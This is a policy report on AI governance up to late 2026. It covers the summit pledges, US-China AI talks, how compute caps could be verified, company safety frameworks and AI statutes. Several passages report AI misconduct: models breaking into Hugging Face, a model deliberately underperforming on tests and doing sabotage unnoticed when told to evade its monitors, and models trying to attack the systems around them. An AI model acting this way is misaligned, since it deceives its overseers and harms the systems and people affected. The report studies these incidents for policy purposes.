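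## What have governments promised at AI summits?

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and nothing they agreed to there limits the training or release of a frontier model. They came closest in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers planned to define thresholds for severe risk, but they didn't say what should happen if a model crossed one. The US and China also discussed AI safety at three meetings in 2026. They agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but President Trump ruled out slowing down.

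### Four summits, from safety to access

None of the summit texts is a treaty, so a government that ignores one faces no legal consequences.

| Summit | Who signed | Who didn't | Closest thing to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | – | Developers of powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
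| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | US, UK | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | – | None |

At Bletchley Park, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three passages in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) bear on what developers do:

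- Developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them.
- Governments "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.
- Countries will build their own risk-based policies, which may differ according to national circumstances.

A company could train a model of any size without going against any of these promises. The signatories also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

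The Seoul summit produced three texts, all reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers' statement is the most specific. Its two examples of severe risk are a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers acknowledged the "necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous models. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for such risks and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

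The ministers also recognised that governments should set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, but only those that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models that companies keep for internal use. Only the companies that made separate pledges in Seoul promised to stop work under certain conditions.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds. ANI (2025) describes the statement's themes as a diverse AI ecosystem, human rights, inequality and help for developing countries. The US and the UK refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

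By the New Delhi summit, safety had almost disappeared from the agenda. The summit's declaration, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The Bletchley text used "safety" a dozen times. The New Delhi declaration mostly concerns spreading AI's benefits through cheaper access, worker training, scientific research and energy efficiency. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

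The US, the UK, China and Russia all signed the declaration in New Delhi. The embassy lists 89 signatories, while Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 88 and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists 91, probably because some joined late. The declaration was easy to sign because it requires nothing of its signatories. Most of them also have no frontier developers, so they stand to gain more from access to American and Chinese models than from limits on building them.

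### What the summits set up

The summits produced institutions. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), around the time of the Bletchley summit. It also commissioned a report on the science of AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a government statement to the UK Parliament. This became the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for governments. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit and the first full version before the Paris summit.

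In Seoul, ten governments and the EU agreed to form an international network of safety institutes, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports. Its members planned to share test methods and information about models' capabilities and risks. The American institute, later renamed CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let it test their models before and after release.

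These bodies have had some influence on developers. Before Bletchley, the British government encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies, and several did. Government testers now regularly examine unreleased models and sometimes find flaws that companies then fix. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said that CAISI had found security holes in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

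Neither AISI nor CAISI can block a release, and neither is publicly known to have stopped a training run. When the US government cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export law instead.

It is also hard to tell how much of this testing the summits caused. President Biden signed Order 14110, with its reporting duty for developers, two days before the Bletchley summit began, and the leading companies were already testing their models for dangerous abilities. The summits probably helped most with cooperation between countries. Britain and the US could have set up institutes on their own, but shared methods make it easier for them to run joint tests, such as their July 2026 test of Kimi K3.

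### What the US and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI by November. Both governments announced these two steps. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but official Chinese accounts in November still referred to artificial intelligence.

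Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in a November speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The channel would let either country promptly warn the other about a serious incident. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company's computers, for example, a call could keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. The channel wouldn't restrict what either country builds. The leaders still had to settle details of the channel in Shenzhen on 19 November, and it is not publicly clear whether it is working yet.

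The two governments' accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not specify them. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

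On AI, the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". It mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement. Bessent's version is compatible with this but goes much further. The White House had not released its own account by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. There is no joint text, so the evidence for the military agreement is mainly what American officials say about it.

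In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* reported. The 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi covers many more decisions but is vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough. A human is formally involved even if an officer approves hundreds of computer-chosen targets after only a few seconds on each. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

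The agreement does not affect the training of frontier models, and Bessent explicitly separated it from the race to build them. "We must stay ahead," he said (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

Trump has consistently opposed slowing AI development, even as some AI companies and their staff called for a slower pace. In September, he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and accused China of wanting to stop American progress. A few hours before the Shenzhen meeting, he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had told the same summit that it was "past time" for international rules. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both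 wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

These statements fit together if Trump is willing to make a small deal with Xi but not to accept rules from an international body. Xi, by contrast, promoted such a body in 2025, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set rules for all countries, as Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports. China has an obvious interest in rules that would hold back the leading country, so its support for them doesn't show that it would let inspectors into its own data centres. The Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which can't have made China more willing to allow inspections.

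### Could anyone verify a real limit?

Suppose the US and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice the largest known run. Each would want proof that the other was complying. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a developer who wanted to cheat over a full year would need

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 80,000 H100s

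Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The cheat would therefore need less than 0.4% of them.

Verifiers could combine three methods.

A chip register would require factories to report the serial number of every AI chip they made, and owners to report whenever they sold or moved one. This is practical for Nvidia's chips because TSMC makes nearly all of them. But China makes AI chips too, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Chips sold before the register began would be harder to trace. Exporters already keep some of this information, but the Megaspeed case suggests their records can be unreliable.

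A data centre running 80,000 H100s uses roughly 100 megawatts, as much as 80,000 American homes. A site that large would be hard to hide, but several smaller ones would be easier to hide. Once inspectors found a site, they would count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. They could do this with existing technology, but no agreement gives them the right to enter. A count doesn't show what the chips are computing. Inspectors could look for the heavy traffic between chips that is typical of pretraining, but much post-training consists of a model writing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

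A chip could keep a tamper-resistant log of its work and regularly record a digital fingerprint of the weights it was training. The developer would later declare its training runs, and a verifier would repeat short, randomly chosen parts of them to check that the fingerprints matched. To protect trade secrets, the verifier could do this on a sealed computer that both sides trusted.

If the logs were reliable, inspectors would need to check surprisingly few of them. When a fraction f of registered chips takes part in a forbidden run, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of n chips is

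1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 0.4%, a sample of 750 chips gives a 95% chance of catching the cheat. But sampling works only for chips on the register, so it can't find 80,000 smuggled chips in an undeclared warehouse.

Hardware checks are the least ready of the three. Location checks are close to practical use, but checks on what a chip is computing are still at the research stage. They would also have to withstand attacks by a government that physically holds the chip, which is much harder than stopping an ordinary thief. Chips already in use would need new software or have to be replaced.

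Supporters of binding limits can point out that very few countries would have to agree at first. The US and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and their companies build nearly all frontier models. Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. The 2010 New START treaty let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. The US and China also both say they want AI to stay under human control, which gives them at least one shared reason to limit it.

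The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, though. Data centres hold customers' private data and companies' most valuable secrets, and some are also used for military work, so each country would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. A government can also stop allowing inspections it once accepted, as Russia did when it suspended its part in New START in 2023.

Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit. If they triple what each operation achieves every year, then after two years a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would achieve as much as one of 10²⁷ did at the start. To hold capabilities constant, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and by then anyone cheating would need only about 9,000 hidden H100s. If a country had trained a forbidden model before inspections began, it could keep the weights on a few disks.

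A limit on the largest training runs would look verifiable for a few years if the US and China opened their factories and data centres to inspectors. A permanent cap on capabilities looks much harder to verify. The main obstacle for now is political. Trump told reporters the day after he met Xi that "whoever wins SI wins," and he sees no reason to stop because he thinks the US is winning.

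## Have companies kept their Seoul safety commitments?

Twenty AI companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and by the latest counts twelve of them have published the safety framework they promised. A framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Only eight of the twelve companies said in their frameworks when they would stop developing a model, and outside reviewers found in July 2026 that four of those eight had weakened or dropped that promise. Frameworks can still affect a company's work. In August 2026, OpenAI held back some work on GPT-6 Astra, partly because its framework required stronger safeguards.

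### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more joined in February 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight clauses, most of which leave an important decision to the company.

| Clause | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
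|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before deploying it, and before and during training | Whether to test during training, which it does "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds above which a severe risk is intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To continue only if the remaining risks stay below the thresholds, and otherwise to stop | Whether they do stay below ("if they assess") |
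| V | To keep improving its tests and safeguards | How much to invest |
| VI | To assign staff and resources to all this | How much is "sufficient" |
| VII | To report publicly on its progress | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in its assessments | Whether they take part ("if at all") |

Clause IV contains the only promise to stop work on a model. Companies agree that, "in the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can keep its risks below the thresholds. Suppose a company finds that its new model could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent, so it adds a filter that blocks such questions. If its own staff decide the filter is good enough, the company can release the model without breaking its promise, even if every outside expert disagrees.

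Under the Seoul commitments, companies have to explain how they chose their thresholds, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. But the commitments allow a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company publishes its reasons. A company can therefore loosen its framework and arguably still meet its commitments.

### Who has published a framework

The companies promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the 16 original signatories after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that the group found six companies had met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

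By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research nonprofit that tests AI models and first proposed such policies in 2023.

| Signatories | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai (Zhipu) |
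| Later four | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Six original signatories still had no framework, the same number that had missed the deadline. If these are the same companies, none of them caught up in the following ten months. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that IBM had summarised its existing AI rules and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

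Some of these companies could argue that they have no frontier models, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, that definition would exempt even Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which is about six months behind the best American models. But the companies knew the definition when they signed, and they still promised a framework by a fixed date.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a frontier safety policy by late 2025. Three of China's strongest developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments.

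### How the published frameworks score

Counting documents shows little about their quality, so several groups have also graded them.

| Study | What it assessed | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | 16 original signatories | Parts of the Seoul promise | No grade above B-; six companies got an F |
| METR, December 2025 | 12 frameworks | Presence of nine common elements | Nine say when to halt deployment, eight when to halt development |
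| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 12 frameworks | 65 criteria for managing risk | 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Nine developers, including some that never signed | 37 indicators of safety practice | Best grade C+; three companies failed |

The third study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored companies' frameworks against demanding criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed serious risks for decades. Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest. No company scored even 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the companies use words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Many also write that they "may consider" a pause, which doesn't commit them to pausing.

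Companies could raise their low scores by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, so a vague document would lower a careful company's score, and a well-drafted one might raise a careless company's.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports how the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, graded AI companies. Its seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, and called this "moving the goalposts". Several reviewers are prominent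 advocates of stricter AI safety, so their grades are probably harsher than another panel's would be. But readers can check the finding about pauses by comparing successive versions of the companies' documents.

Mistral replied that the institute's approach penalises companies that publish their weights, because those companies' customers choose the safeguards. That may be a fair complaint about some of the 37 indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no Seoul framework, since the commitments make no exception for open models.

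Checking whether companies do what their frameworks say is harder. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades vague commitments directly will have to rely heavily on interpretation. A company could first turn its commitments into specific controls. For instance, "Protect the weights" could become a rule that two people must approve every copy, which an auditor could check in the access records.

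*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) ran into the same problem with earlier pledges, made to the White House in 2023. The researchers broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies averaged 54% overall, but only 17% on protecting model weights. A company may protect its weights well without publishing how, so a low score could reflect secrecy rather than neglect. The researchers recommend that companies report what they changed because of a pledge, something the 2023 pledges did not require.

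### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains that promise.

The old promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic strengthened its defences against theft and misuse and tested its models on a schedule. According to Anthropic (2026), the company found in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse. This suggests that staff took the rules seriously enough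 to check whether the company had followed them, but also that the company could change a rule it had trouble meeting.

Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a much higher one.

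Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the policy's rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has moved protecting model weights against well-resourced state hackers to the industry recommendations.

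Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a careful developer's models create a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's create a 2% risk, for a total of about 3%. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to 2%. Staying in the race is safer only if it cuts the rival's risk by more than one percentage point, for example because the rival copies the careful developer's safeguards. This could be true, but Anthropic hasn't shown that it is, and the company also earns money by staying.

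The new policy still promises delays in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models:

- Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them.

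These promises are unlikely to bind soon. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic and OpenAI were also close together at the top of Epoch AI's index in November 2026, so Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

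Anthropic's rules have always depended partly on what its competitors do. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Both versions started with strict rules that Anthropic could relax if others did not follow, whereas version 3.0 starts with looser rules that Anthropic will tighten if others adopt stricter rules too.

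Other companies have similar clauses. Google wrote in its early 2025 framework that its adoption of some safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta promised to protect a dangerous model against theft only as far as "commercially practicable". Each exception may be reasonable by itself, but if every company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the whole industry can lower its standards without anyone breaking a rule. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening.

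Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if rivals made no similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The footnote supports Karnofsky on what the policy allowed, but people who relied on what staff told them have good reason to feel misled.

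In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments persuasive. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, were critical of the new version at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would break. They also point out that the old policy discouraged staff from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause.

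In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals, as well as a risk report every three to six months, including on some models that it uses only internally. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports. The public could learn more from these reports than it did from the old policy, but Anthropic can report a high risk and release the model anyway.

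It is debatable whether this change breaks the Seoul commitments. The text allows companies to change how they meet the commitments, and Anthropic explained its change publicly, as the text requires. But clause IV still requires companies to stop if they can't keep risks below their thresholds. Anthropic could argue that it can set those thresholds relative to the risk its competitors already create, because the text lets companies consider "other relevant risk factors". On that reading, clause IV would forbid very little.

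### GPT-6 Astra reaches the "Critical" level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it meets either of these conditions:

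- it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rules for the first time in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
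| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra with restricted cyber features |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the company's new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also says that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

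The framework caused only part of this. In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week training pause as a response to that incident. The company would probably have tightened security even if Astra had been weaker. But it tied some measures directly to the finding of 7 August, including monitoring every use of Astra with outside tools. On 18 August, it said a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until they met the new rules. These measures are the best public evidence so far that a framework's threshold slowed work inside a leading laboratory, although OpenAI has not said how much they slowed Astra's development.

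OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. The company would have needed some of that time for ordinary tests and launch preparations, so not all of the 27 days count as delay. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for the most advanced cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could interrupt other customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

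OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Some of its evidence is encouraging. In simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Astra never tried, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. On a set of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse would still have had to get past other safeguards.

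More worryingly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that when researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it decided to release the model. The framework gave nobody outside the company the power to block the release, though a regulator or an outside board might also have approved it.

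The episode also exposes a weakness in rules triggered by test results. OpenAI promised extra safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but its tests pointed to that level only after Astra had the abilities, so part of Astra's development took place under weaker rules. To avoid this, a company would have to predict a model's abilities before training it or apply the strictest rules to every large training run.

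OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company says it wants the framework to cover safeguards throughout training, which would make it stricter. But a model has just reached the highest level, "Critical", and OpenAI could also use the rewrite to change what counts as "Critical". The new definition will therefore matter more than the number of new controls.

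### What Seoul can take credit for

Anthropic published its safety framework eight months before the Seoul summit and OpenAI published its own in December 2023, so neither came from the summit. Google DeepMind's framework came out a few days before the summit. The Seoul text may have made it more embarrassing for these companies to abandon their policies, but it didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its best-known promise.

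The nine other frameworks came later, probably in part because of the Seoul commitments. Meta published its framework shortly before the Paris deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Seoul was not the only influence. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and some may have expected laws to require one. California, New York and the EU have since adopted such laws.

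The later frameworks were also less likely to set conditions for halting development. In METR's December 2025 count, all three early frameworks set them, but only five of the nine later ones did. The other four came from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which had all promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control.

The clearest achievement of the Seoul commitments is therefore that more companies have published safety policies, which outsiders can compare and check for changes. None of the scoring studies compares how a company tested or released its models before and after signing, so they can't show whether the commitments changed anything beyond what companies publish.

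## Do statutes restrict developers more tightly?

Statutes bind developers more firmly than summit pledges do, but they mostly require publishing and reporting. California, New York and Illinois give officials no power to stop a model. The European Commission can take a model off the EU market, and Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot from the public, but developers don't need approval from either to start a training run. By early December 2026, the Commission had sent AI companies questions under its new powers but had not announced a fine or an order.

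| Law | Whom it covers | Before training | Before release | Maximum fine | Start | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing a model will pass 10²⁵ | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; above 10²⁵, also testing and risk reduction | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Yes, within the EU market |
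| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | No duty tied to a run | Published safety framework and a report on the model | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | No duty tied to a run | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Much the same | No duty tied to a run | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | No |
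| China's 2023 rules | Public AI services that can influence opinion | No permission needed | Security assessment and filing | Set by other laws | August 2023 | Yes, by refusing a filing or suspending a service |

### Which models the thresholds catch

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about a month to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and nearly ten months to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above the EU threshold but below the American one. The EU threshold covers GPT-4 but not the stronger Kimi K2 Thinking. However, the European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it isn't one.

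Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ training operations today, but cites forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It adds that the state laws apply to developers based anywhere if people in those states can use their models.

### What the American states require

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

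The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. By the time it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Most laws require less reporting on internal use, but the state keeps these summaries secret and cannot order a company to act on them.

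The duty to comply matters most because it can turn a company's own promise into a legal obligation. If a framework rules out releasing a model without a certain safeguard, a company that releases it anyway breaks California law. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, and no penalty has become public.

Under SB 53, a company can drop a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also leave the promise out of that framework from the start. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This probably raised no legal problem, because Anthropic had described that policy as voluntary and written a separate framework to comply with SB 53.

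California's fines are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about $1.1 million an hour in 2025, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity would probably cost the company more than the fine.

Under the incident rules, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in may have fallen outside the definition, unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

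Lawmakers considered stronger rules than they enacted. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. A California Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that delayed the audits until 2030 to give enough auditors time to set up. Of the three states, New York came closest to directly limiting releases. Its legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped the ban in later amendments.

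Illinois brought audits back by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied, not whether its model is safe enough to release. California's 2026 laws SB 813 and AB 1405 grew out of proposals for state-approved bodies to certify AI developers and for a register of AI auditors. Those proposals also dealt with who checks AI, and would not have required developers to get a state licence before releasing a model.

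### Where officials can block something

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." A provider that ignores such a request can be fined. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can first evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code.

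A company that withdrew a model from Europe would lose its customers there, but it could still sell the model elsewhere and its own researchers could still use it. The prospect of withdrawal could nevertheless affect decisions made before release, since few companies want to build a product they can't sell in Europe. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have been about $135 million, far more than California could fine it for a single violation.

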